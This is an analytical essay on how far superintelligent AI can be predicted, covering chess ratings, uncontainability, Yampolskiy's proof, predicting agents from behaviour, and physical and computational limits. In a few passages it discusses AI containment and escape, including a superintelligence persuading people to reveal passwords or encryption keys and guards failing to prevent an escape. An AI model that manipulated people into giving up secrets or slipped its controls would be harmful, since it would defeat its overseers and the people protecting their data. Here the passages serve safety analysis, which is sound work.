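Chess ratings let us put figures on the difference. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Equal players each expect 0.5. An advantage of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and an advantage of 1,000 points raises it to about 0.997. Over a thousand games, the weaker player would expect about three points in total.

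Suppose an observer can guess each of the stronger player's moves with probability 0.5, and that the guesses are independent. The probability of foreseeing a sequence of 40 moves is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. So the same observer can be almost certain of the result and have practically no chance of foreseeing how the game will go. The figure of 0.5 is only illustrative, but even an observer who guessed right nine times in ten would foresee all 40 moves only about 1.5% of the time.

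The contrast is larger in measured data. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compared several neural networks with Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs. One network chose the same move as Stockfish in 36.58% of positions. Its tournament rating was 1,467, against 2,689 for Stockfish. By the Elo formula, Stockfish's expected score against it is about 0.999 points per game. If we treat the network's choices as independent guesses, its chance of matching 40 moves in a row is about three in a billion billion.

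### What the inference needs

*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, gives an example from outside chess. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the friend will turn at any given junction, but you are confident of reaching the airport, and you would be just as confident if the drive began somewhere else.

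According to Yudkowsky, you have to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. You also have to assume that the airport can be reached. In general, the inference requires a known goal, evidence of competence in the domain, and an outcome that the domain allows.

Predicting an outcome from an agent's skill usually requires knowing the agent's goal. Suppose a chess grandmaster plays her six-year-old nephew on his birthday. The Elo formula gives her a near-certain win, but she wants him to enjoy himself and may well let him win, and her skill helps her lose convincingly. An observer who assumes she is trying to win could therefore be confident of the wrong result. Some predictions don't require knowing an agent's goal, but they need a separate argument about what agents with many different goals have in common.

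To predict an outcome from an agent's competence, we need to know that it is competent at the task in question and how it compares with its opposition. Kasparov's chess rating gives no reason to bet on him at bridge, and your friend's driving record doesn't show that he knows the way to the airport in a city he moved to yesterday. If Deep Blue plays an equally strong program, the rating formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, and knowing that both are strong doesn't help us pick the winner. Similarly, if several superintelligences want incompatible things, we can't predict from their intelligence alone which will succeed.

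The domain can limit what any player can achieve, however intelligent. Nobody can win a chess game with only the two kings left on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, in which even a perfect player can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategy. In both games, an observer who predicted a win for the more intelligent player would be wrong.

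Even when all three conditions hold, the prediction leaves out a great deal. "Kasparov wins" is consistent with a vast number of final positions, so knowing that he will win doesn't tell you whether a particular one of his pawns will survive. People who ask about the Singularity often want to know what will happen to humanity, which is like asking about the pawn. Knowing that a superintelligence will achieve its goal answers their question only if that goal concerns humanity or plainly conflicts with what people need.

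*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses Vingean uncertainty to explain why it is so hard to describe concretely how a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe, and adds that we already see this uncertainty with current systems. The explanation is fair, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. Someone who predicts one still has to give reasons to think the AI would have a harmful goal and the competence to achieve it.

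Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had programmed it in. An AI designing its own successor would likewise want to know the successor's goal, and it would have to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do in each situation. At most, it could establish general statements, such as that the successor will always choose the action it judges best for the goal. AI theorists call this problem *Vingean reflection*. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results up to then covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that settle for any outcome above a set threshold.

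### Strategies that nobody thought of

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* in a domain if we can't survey all the strategies open to it there. This is usually because the agent is smarter than we are, but Arbital mentions that it can also happen with a program that is less capable than a person overall, if the program searches a part of the problem that people handle badly. Many anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things involve such programs, so a surprising strategy is weak evidence of superior intelligence.

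In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that we don't, and we would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if we saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but if shown the plans for an air conditioner, without an explanation or a working model, they would have no reason to think it would work. LessWrong's *strong uncontainability* gives the same example, set in the tenth century, and names some of the missing facts: how pressure is related to temperature, and how electricity can power a compressor. A person who drew the exact blueprint by accident would still see no point in building it.

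The outcome in this example is easier to predict than the actions that produce it. If our eleventh-century reader had somehow learned that people a thousand years later would dislike hot rooms and be very good at changing the temperature of things, the reader could have predicted cool houses without understanding a single component. Judging what is possible is harder. The reader might reasonably have believed that nothing could make a room cooler than both the river and the air outside, and so have ruled out something that many households now have. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* makes the general point that strong uncontainability may mean we can't easily set a low upper limit on an agent's success.

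How serious this is depends on the domain. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain*, a domain is rich relative to our intelligence to the extent that its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and what we know of its workings doesn't let us easily set absolute limits on what can happen. In a closed domain, we know all the rules. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* makes chess closed by imagining a universe that contains only the board and the players, with the rules of chess as its only laws of physics. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other options that real chess players have, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referee and switching the pieces when nobody is looking.

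| Domain | Can people find all the best strategies? | Do known rules limit what can happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe as a pure game | Yes | Yes |
| Chess as a pure game | No | Yes |
| A chess match between people in a room | No | Only loosely |
| Persuading a human being | No | Only loosely |

Some features of a pure chess game are predictable even when the moves aren't. Nobody can say what Stockfish will play, but the rules keep each of its bishops on squares of one colour. The limits of persuasion are harder to identify, because human psychology is complicated, much of it is unknown, and people have often been surprised by the tricks that worked on them. A safety plan that relies on nobody being talked into anything therefore assumes limits that nobody has established.

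A problem can also be hard without being rich. Arbital describes one where the best solution is like a single peak on a flat plain, so nothing shows whether a search is getting closer. Guessing a long random password is like this. A superintelligence that could only guess would have little advantage over a much less intelligent machine of the same speed, but one that could talk to the owner might persuade them to reveal the password.

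Those who expect strong uncontainability in most domains appeal to history. People in the tenth century could not have correctly said what people in the twentieth would be unable to do, although both belonged to the same species. According to LessWrong, there is no obvious reason why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. The opposing argument is that we know some domains very well. For example, we understand chemistry well enough to say that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Both arguments can be right, since even an agent that is strongly uncontainable in most domains would be containable in some, such as tic-tac-toe.

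### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn Vinge's principle into a theorem. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even if we know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
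2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The last two statements contradict each other, so the supposition must be false.

Even if every step is sound, the proof shows only that a person could not predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions. The subtitle of the later journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* accordingly includes the words "All Actions". Someone could predict 999,999 of every million decisions without contradicting the proof. The proof can't show that every decision is unpredictable, because matching a superintelligence once would not make anyone its equal. A chess beginner, for example, can predict Deep Blue's move whenever it has only one legal move.

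Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance, and that Deep Blue's makers could foresee that it would play to win. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that people can still make it safer. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, similarly concludes that those resting on pure deduction rule out only complete guarantees of security. It also finds that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

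The modest conclusion still matters for controlling a superintelligence, since a guard who foresees all but one of a prisoner's moves may fail to prevent an escape. It offers little support for Vinge's claim that we can't know what the world will be like.

### Whether predicting a mind makes you its equal

The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions is as intelligent as that mind. A LessWrong commenter objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by running its calculations by hand. Like Sullivan's person with pencil and paper, they would be far too slow for the prediction to be useful, but it would be correct.

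Whether this refutes the proof depends on whether intelligence includes speed. If it does, the person with the pencil predicts every move but is still much less intelligent than Deep Blue, so the third step fails. If it doesn't, the person is as intelligent as Deep Blue, and no program can be smarter than a patient person with enough paper, so the fourth step describes something that could not be a program. Yampolskiy could avoid this dilemma by requiring each prediction to come before the decision. His claim would then be more plausible, but it would depend on how fast the two minds work and would no longer follow from a definition.

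An engineer with a copy of the system could predict its every decision without becoming any more intelligent herself. She could run the copy on a faster computer, give it exactly the same inputs, and read each decision before the original makes it. The engineer and the copy together are as intelligent as the original, but the definition of superintelligence compares it with unaided people. In practice, however, she would have to know the original's inputs in advance, and she would be running a possibly dangerous system to find out what it does.

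*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and physics, addresses the same question for human choices. A theorem of computer science suggests that predicting an agent may take as much computing as the agent uses. An agent that hears a prediction can also defeat it by doing something else. But nothing in these arguments prevents Alice from predicting Bob, even if she is less clever than he is, provided that she has the computing power and doesn't tell him the prediction in advance. She could prove to him afterwards that she had predicted his choice.

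Chess offers some support for Yampolskiy's third step. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes neural networks trained to predict how Stockfish 16 would evaluate each possible move. The best of them reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, without searching through future moves. Learning to predict a stronger player's judgements made the networks, but not the researchers who trained them, very strong players.

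Predicting some of an agent's actions does not make a forecaster as capable as the agent. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, the researchers' own network chose the same move as Stockfish about 41% of the time but was rated more than 900 points lower. More agreement did not always mean better play. One network matched 28.89% of Stockfish's moves and had a rating of 1,078, while another matched 27.34% and had a rating of 1,186. Many of the matches may come in positions where the choice hardly matters, and one blunder can lose a game. A forecaster could therefore predict a large share of a superintelligence's decisions while remaining much less capable than it, as people would be if their forecasts worked at all.

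### Ruling out decisions from past behaviour

Recent mathematical work on prediction mostly does not compare levels of intelligence. *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (2026) proves that no computable method can correctly predict every program in a very general class. The proof assumes that such a method exists and constructs a program whose behaviour contradicts the method's prediction. Such a program need not be intelligent, and a method that fails on it might still work well on the programs people care about.

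*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) sketches a proof that no consistent reasoning system can compute, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. This limit would apply to a superintelligence as well as to humans.

A result from Google DeepMind is more useful here because it shows when an observer *can* rule something out. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) considered an AI that always chooses what its internal model of the world ranks best. The observer can't see this model, but has watched the AI's decisions and their results in one environment and wants to predict its decisions in another. The AI is *weakly predictable* if the observer can provably rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can provably rule out all but one.

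Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how well each works for its patients, whose blood pressure varies. It then has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The researchers construct two internal models that fit everything the observer has seen equally well. Under one, treatment A will succeed for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%, while under the other, A will succeed for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, so it can't rule out either treatment.

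The record narrows the range of possible advantages that the AI sees in B over A from [−1, +1] to [−0.4, +0.8]. Since that range still includes zero, the AI might prefer either treatment. The example also shows why evidence of competence has to come from the right domain. If the first model is true and the AI has the second, it will prescribe A and help 20% of the new patients when it could have helped 80%, even though it judged its original patients perfectly.

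An observer can rule out more if the new circumstances were common in the old environment, or if the AI has a record in several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The same is true if the observer can't assume any connection between the AI's real goal and the measure of success in the record. A fairly close connection restores some limits. If the AI counts at least 90% of the recorded successes as successes by its own standard, B's advantage in the example must lie between −0.64 and +0.82.

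This result supports Vinge better than Yampolskiy's proof does. The arrival of superintelligence would change the world in ways nobody can specify beforehand, so a system's good behaviour until then might not rule out any behaviour afterwards. But the result applies to observers who know only the system's behaviour. The same researchers show that even partial knowledge of cause and effect in the environment gives tighter limits on what the AI will choose. An observer who cannot rule out any decision may also still be able to foresee the outcome, as in chess, if there is good reason to think the AI's competence will carry over to the new environment.

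## Limits set by physics, mathematics and computation

Some things are impossible for any mind, so a forecaster can rule them out without knowing what a superintelligence wants, how it thinks or what machines people will build. Nielsen suggested starting with these exclusions. Forecasters can still make them even if future technology does everything the laws of physics allow, as his Defeatist Hypothesis supposes.

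Nielsen's first example, the ban on faster-than-light signals, shows how a theory can imply a limit that isn't obvious. According to special relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about when distant events happen. Suppose Alice, on Earth, sends a message to a station ten light years away, and it arrives after only one year. As it arrives, a ship is passing the station, heading away from Earth at half the speed of light. In the ship's reference frame, the message arrives 4.6 years before Alice sends it. If the crew has a transmitter as fast as hers, their reply reaches her about 3.2 years before she sends her message, and she could then decide not to send it.

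His second example dates from 1982, when two groups of physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any machine that copies unknown quantum states. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be 0, 1 or a combination of the two. A copier would have to turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine's output for a combination of 0 and 1 is the same combination of its outputs for each. Given an equal combination of 0 and 1, the copier would therefore produce an equal combination of 00 and 11. But two separate copies of the original would be an equal combination of 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the copier fails.

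Physicists had known every fact in this proof since the 1920s, but they took more than half a century to notice the result. Nielsen concluded that even with a complete theory of physics, we would still have a lot of work to do to understand its consequences, including the limits it sets.

The no-cloning theorem rules out a device that perfectly copies any unknown quantum state. Computers can still copy ordinary files, because plain 0s and 1s can be copied perfectly, and the theorem also permits rough copies of unknown states. It does stop an eavesdropper from secretly making perfect copies of the qubits that two people are using to agree on an encryption key. A superintelligent eavesdropper would face the same limit, though it could still try to get the key in other ways, such as bribing one of the two people.

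### How fast and how cheaply matter can compute

Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to Earth's diameter. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, like the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, that delay would seem to last almost twelve hours. A planet-wide mind with parts that fast would be more like a group of people exchanging letters than like one person, because each part would have to wait that long to hear from the far side. We can therefore rule out a mind that fills the planet, thinks that fast, and is as closely connected as a human brain.

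Energy may also limit how fast a computer can run. Each operation in an ordinary computer changes the machine's state to one fully distinguishable from the last. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds for such a change, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd inferred that no computer can perform more than 2*E*/(πħ) operations per second. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules (*E* = *mc*²), so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

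Reaching this speed would mean turning all of the computer's matter into energy. Lloyd compared the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. He also estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10^40 operations per second if each of its 10^25 atomic nuclei stored one bit and changed 10^15 times a second. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the combined speed of all the world's electronic computers at about 10^21 operations per second, so the kilogram of ordinary matter would be about ten billion billion times as fast.

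*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) identified a gap in Lloyd's inference. It described quantum systems that carry out any number of steps while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. At each moment the system's state is spread over a large share of the steps, so advancing by one step hardly changes it. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the steps stay in order. These designs have no upper limit on operations per second per unit of energy.

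Jordan still thought it unlikely that our universe allows unlimited speed. If there is a maximum density of bits and no signal travels faster than light, neighbouring bits can't interact in less time than light takes to travel between them. For atoms 10^−10 metres apart, that is about 3 × 10^−19 seconds. A kilogram with 10^25 bits could then perform at most about 3 × 10^43 operations per second. So there is probably still a limit, but it depends on how closely bits can be packed as well as on their energy.

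Today's engineers have more trouble with heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of heat, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so when a computer resets a bit that could have been 0 or 1, the difference must survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. According to Reilly and Lloyd, a modern transistor releases about 10^−16 joules per operation, about 35,000 times the minimum.

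Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only steps that can be run backwards, which have no minimum heat output. The machine can draw energy from a battery for each operation and return it afterwards. In practice it will make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, so Lloyd expected any real computer to release some heat.

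John von Neumann had earlier supposed, wrongly, that *every* operation must release about this much heat. Using his figure to limit what a future civilisation could compute would have ruled out machines that physics allows.

### Problems that stay hard for any computer

Nielsen's other example, from computer science, is the Succinct Circuit Value problem. A circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one. If the whole circuit and its inputs are written out, you can find its output by working through the gates in order. In the succinct version, you get only a short program that takes the number of any gate and returns the gate's type and which other gates feed into it.

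A short program can describe an enormous circuit. With 230-bit gate numbers, the circuit can have 2^230 gates, or about 1.7 × 10^69. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second since the Big Bang, would have evaluated about a seventh of them by now.

There might be a shortcut that finds the output without visiting every gate. For ordinary computers, the time hierarchy theorem implies that no shortcut makes the problem efficiently solvable, meaning solvable in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description. The proof uses a program we can call Contrary:

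1. Contrary reads the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for up to 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer.
2. Suppose some efficient program, F, always gives the same answers as Contrary.
3. Give F its own text, padded with blank lines if necessary so that F finishes within 2^*n* steps. Contrary, given the same text, sees F's answer and gives the opposite one.
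4. So F and Contrary disagree, which contradicts the supposition.

Therefore, no efficient program can do what Contrary does. A programmer can quickly translate any run of Contrary into a succinct description of a circuit. An efficient method for Succinct Circuit Value would then give an efficient way to do what Contrary does, so no such method can exist.

No proof of this seems to exist for quantum computers, although Nielsen wrote that researchers had found one. To contradict an efficient quantum program, Contrary would have to simulate it, and every known way to do this on an ordinary computer can take exponentially more steps than the quantum program. For any fixed power of *n*, a version of Contrary could still contradict every quantum program that runs within that many steps. But a version that covered all powers at once would take longer than Succinct Circuit Value, so the argument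 fails. It also fails for ordinary computers that toss coins.

Almost no computer scientists expect quantum computers to solve Succinct Circuit Value efficiently, but nobody has proved that they can't. Nielsen could have had a proof if he had chosen a problem that provably takes more than exponential time on an ordinary computer. An ordinary computer can do in exponential time anything a quantum computer can do efficiently, so a quantum computer couldn't solve such a problem efficiently.

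Even where the proof holds, the theorem concerns how the solving time grows as the problem gets larger. It doesn't settle how long any particular size takes, so it doesn't establish Nielsen's claim that modestly sized cases are impossible in practice. It also concerns only the hardest cases. Researchers have proved that finding how a chain of amino acids will fold is very hard in simplified models of proteins, but AI programs now predict the shapes of most natural proteins well. Natural selection has favoured chains that fold reliably, so the proteins that biologists care about are mostly not the hard cases. A forecaster who cites a hardness proof as a limit on a superintelligence has to show that the superintelligence would need to solve the hard cases.

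Many of the limits that would matter more are still unknown. For example, nobody has proved that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, and most modern encryption depends on such problems existing. Nielsen saw open questions like this as a reason to keep working, since we would learn something from each answer about what any future machine can do.

### Chaos and the price of looking ahead

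In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no real intelligence could come close to this, however much computing power it had. They define a superintelligence as one that can have any amount of memory and computing power but must obey the laws of physics, so any limit on it also applies to every lesser mind.

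Their argument depends on chaos, the tendency of small errors in some systems to grow exponentially. Suppose you measure such a system with an initial error *d*, and errors grow at a rate *L*. After a time *t*, the error is *d* e^(*Lt*). Your forecast fails once the error reaches *D*, the largest that you can tolerate. Setting *d* e^(*Lt*) equal to *D* and solving for the time gives

t = (1/L) ln(D/d).

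Better instruments make *d* smaller, but the forecast lengthens only with the logarithm of the improvement. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/*L*, or about 6.9/*L*, to the length of the forecast, no matter how good it already was. If errors double every day, *L* is 0.69 per day and each thousandfold improvement adds ten days. Heninger and Johnson report that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when guessing from the historical climate of the place works better.

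In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) imagines a frictionless table with three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and 5 centimetres from its neighbours. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. By the next disk, the error has grown at least fivefold. An error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, so the ball might hit the next disk in the middle or miss it altogether.

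A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Placing the ball a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would add only about nine more.

Heninger claims that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits any intelligence to twelve bounces, but that limit seems too strict. Under the principle, the more precisely you fix an object's position, the less precisely you can fix its velocity, but for something as heavy as a pinball this trade-off only matters at distances much smaller than an atom. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow an effective error of around 10^−17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. By the same formula, the player would then get about 22 bounces. That is only ten more, so his main point still holds.

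Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. We know that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't say whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable and that a superintelligence might predict them better than we do. But in more complicated systems, the statistics themselves can drift unpredictably.

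Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects a whole brain. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that if chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people over long periods. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay objected that ordinary swindlers already manipulate people without being able to predict their every thought. This seems right, because a swindler only needs to know that most people will answer an urgent message from their bank.

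### Steering instead of forecasting

The same commenters objected more generally that intelligent agents mostly act on the world rather than just predict it. People cope with the weather by building houses that are comfortable in any weather. Heninger had noticed that professional pinball players do something similar. They avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that returns it to them. He took this as evidence of a limit on skill, but a reply to *You can’t predict a game of pinball* on LessWrong said that control usually works this way.

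*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a response to the same line of argument, adds that chaotic systems can sometimes be controlled. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings unpredictably, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright. The post also argues that if chaos is everywhere and planning requires prediction, people should be unable to plan too, yet they do. Anyone claiming that chaos would stop a superintelligence would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world that are worth finding.

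One commenter answered that no agent can control more than it can predict. This is partly true, but the agent may only need to predict a very short way ahead. Suppose a player could measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would grow about fivefold between nudges, to half a millimetre, before the player corrected it. The player could keep the ball going for as long as they liked, even though that precision is only good enough to forecast three bounces.

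This kind of control works only while the controller can keep observing and adjusting the system. As another commenter pointed out, a chaotic system soon stops doing what you wanted once you lose contact with it, and opponents who react faster than you do can undo your small adjustments. Chaos therefore rules out some plans. For example, a superintelligence could not say one sentence to a stranger today and know that, without further intervention, it would lead through a long chain of accidents to a particular word in a particular speech ten years from now.

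Steering also affects what humans can foresee. The outdoor temperature on a winter night is hard to predict a month ahead, but the temperature in a room with a thermostat is easy to predict if you know the setting. If a superintelligence took control of things now left to chance, its goals would determine how they turned out, and anyone who knew those goals could foresee some things that are unpredictable today.

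### How much this rules out

Of the physical limits, engineers have come close only to the speed of light, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. The limits on heat and computing speed do little to narrow a forecast for this century, because present technology is far from them and the world could become unrecognisable long before anyone came close.

Physical limits can still help with specific decisions. Suppose someone protects a secret with a 256-bit key and worries that a superintelligence will try every possible key. If each attempt erases just one bit at room temperature, the search would take about 3 × 10^56 joules, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. The calculation rules out this search on a conventional computer, but a reversible computer would not have to release that heat, and a quantum computer would need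 only about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. The owner should also worry that a superintelligence might find a flaw in the code or talk them into revealing the key.

We can't infer much about society from these limits. The ban on faster-than-light signals is equally consistent with human extinction and with a golden age. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting. He wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, which twentieth-century scientists had found hard to forecast even for our own society. To draw conclusions about society from physics, we also need a premise about minds. For example, a government on Earth would wait at least eight and a half years for an answer from the nearest star, so we might expect a colony there to govern itself. But if the government could send a copy of itself along, the colony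 might do just what the government would have ordered.

All of this also assumes that current physics is right. When Benford wrote in 1998 that beings beyond the Singularity would still have to contend with the laws of the universe, Vinge replied that some barriers we regard as immutable may be misconceptions. Von Neumann's mistake about heat is an example. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, reports that physicists have largely disputed Hans Bremermann's early attempt to derive a limit on computing from the uncertainty principle. It also notes Jordan's objection to relying on energy alone.

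These failures cast more doubt on some limits than on others. Von Neumann and Bremermann misjudged what the known laws implied for computers, whereas the ban on faster-than-light signals follows from a theory that physicists have tested for over a century. A better theory would still have to agree with those tests, as Einstein's agrees with Newton's for anything that moves much more slowly than light. Any exceptions are most likely in conditions that nobody has tested, such as those near a black hole. A careful forecaster would give faster-than-light messages a probability very close to zero, but would be much less sure of Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10^50, because someone found a gap in the argument for it after only 17 years.

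## Testing an imagined future against its own assumptions

Physics leaves most imagined futures open, but a forecaster can rule some of them out because their parts don't fit together. Suppose a murder mystery set today traps ten guests in a country house with a killer, and nobody calls the police. The guests all own mobile phones, so the plot fails unless the author adds something, such as a storm that has brought down the nearest phone mast. Imagined futures can fail in the same way:

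1. A scenario includes some capability, along with some other feature of the world.
2. Given certain background assumptions, the capability would undo that feature.
3. So the scenario and the background assumptions can't both be true.

This test rules out a scenario only under the scenario's own assumptions. Anyone who likes the scenario can keep it by giving up one of them, as the novelist does by adding the storm. A scenario that passes the test may still be very unlikely.

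### A galactic empire run by people

In a familiar kind of science fiction, unaltered human beings pilot starships and govern thousands of planets. Vinge came to think that such stories leave something out. Written out in full, his objection is:

1. People who can run such an empire have had many centuries of advanced computing and biology.
2. People with that knowledge could build a superhuman mind.
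3. On one of those planets, somebody would eventually do it.
4. Superhuman minds would then run the empire, and the human crews would be passengers at best.

Vinge still wanted to write about people's adventures among the stars, so he dropped the second premise. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* and related novels, he divided the galaxy into "Zones of Thought" with different natural laws. In the Unthinking Depths, near the centre, even human thought fails. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no mind rises above the human level. Ships and machines work better in the Beyond, farther out, but superhuman "Powers" can exist only in the Transcend, at the galaxy's edge. Vinge said that in his Slow Zone stories technical progress levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

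A writer can save the story in less drastic ways. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) listed sixteen "Zone Barriers", reasons why human and superhuman minds might exist in the same world without the superhuman ones taking over. He thought Vinge's device was not plausible outside fiction, but he gave a moderate probability to "leakage", in which superhuman minds find a way out of our universe and leave it to us.

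The third premise is fairly strong. If each of 1,000 planets had a one in 1,000 chance per century of producing a superhuman mind, and the chances were independent, the probability that none did so in a thousand years would be about 1 in 22,000. An empire that policed every planet could make that outcome more likely, but the author would have to include the policing in the story. The fourth premise is the weakest, because it assumes that superhuman minds would stay and would want to govern. A reader who accepts the other three can still find a human empire plausible if all the superhuman minds have left.

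### Brin's unstable dystopias

In his 1998 comment, Brin wrote that we will not see a future like *Blade Runner* or any other cyberpunk dystopia. Cyberpunk fiction typically shows a world where corporations own extraordinary technology, most people live in squalor, and the law hardly touches the powerful. Brin thought such worlds could not sustain themselves, because their technology is so far ahead of their accountability. He gave only a sketch of the argument, but the rest of his comment suggests these steps:

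1. A cyberpunk world has very powerful technology, including weapons of mass destruction that keep getting easier to obtain.
2. Nobody can hold the people who use it to account.
3. Sooner or later, somebody uses it to bring the society down.
4. So the society must become more accountable, give up the technology or perish.

"Sooner or later" could mean a long time. If the yearly chance of a fatal disaster is 1%, a society has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 5% chance of lasting three. Brin's argument may show that a cyberpunk world would not last forever, but it doesn't rule one out.

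The second premise also leaves out rulers who watch everybody but can't be watched themselves. They could keep dangerous weapons out of private hands without being accountable to anyone. Brin observed that most human cultures suppressed individualism and suspicion of authority because these threatened the stable order on which their ruling classes depended. So history has many examples of stable societies with little accountability, though none had advanced technology. Brin could reply that they couldn't have had it, since he held that science depends on open flows of information. A tyranny might then slowly lose its technology, but its people could suffer for generations in the meantime.

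Brin concluded that our options are a more knowledgeable society, self-destruction, or retreat to a traditional way of life that discourages risky exploration. Vinge considered self-destruction quite plausible. He added that the Singularity, his own version of the more knowledgeable society, might also destroy humanity. He found the retreat to tradition almost as intimidating, since it could mean 10,000 years of old software.

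### Human-level machines for centuries

Many films and novels include robots that are about as clever as people and have stayed that way for generations. The argument against this scenario has four premises:

1. The machines' minds are programs, which their owners can copy and run on faster computers.
2. Some of the machines work on improving AI.
3. Their work eventually produces a machine much more intelligent than a person.
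4. Nobody prevents this.

In his 1998 comment, More disputed the third premise. He accepted that faster computers would probably lead to Vinge's "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that thinks very quickly. But he saw no reason to expect machines to do better than human cognitive scientists, who already have human-level minds and have not managed to raise human intelligence. Chislenko made a similar point about hardware. If engineers can model the intelligence of a small insect today, and in forty years have a million times the memory and speed, they will get only "a lot of very fast insects" unless they also find better designs.

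Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised, but replied that a machine with every human ability would also have a computer's abilities. He imagined a Kasparov who could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. A machine could also have a built-in sense for code, as people have for shapes, which would make it a far better programmer than its builders.

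He then strengthened More's case with the argument that all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might be where every kind of mind gets stuck. But he doubted this, because people can't redesign their own brains, so their intelligence is little evidence of where a program that can redesign itself would stop. He allowed that such a program might stall at the human level if its computing power and its skill as a programmer happened to balance exactly. He guessed that this could last ten years at most, but gave no calculation.

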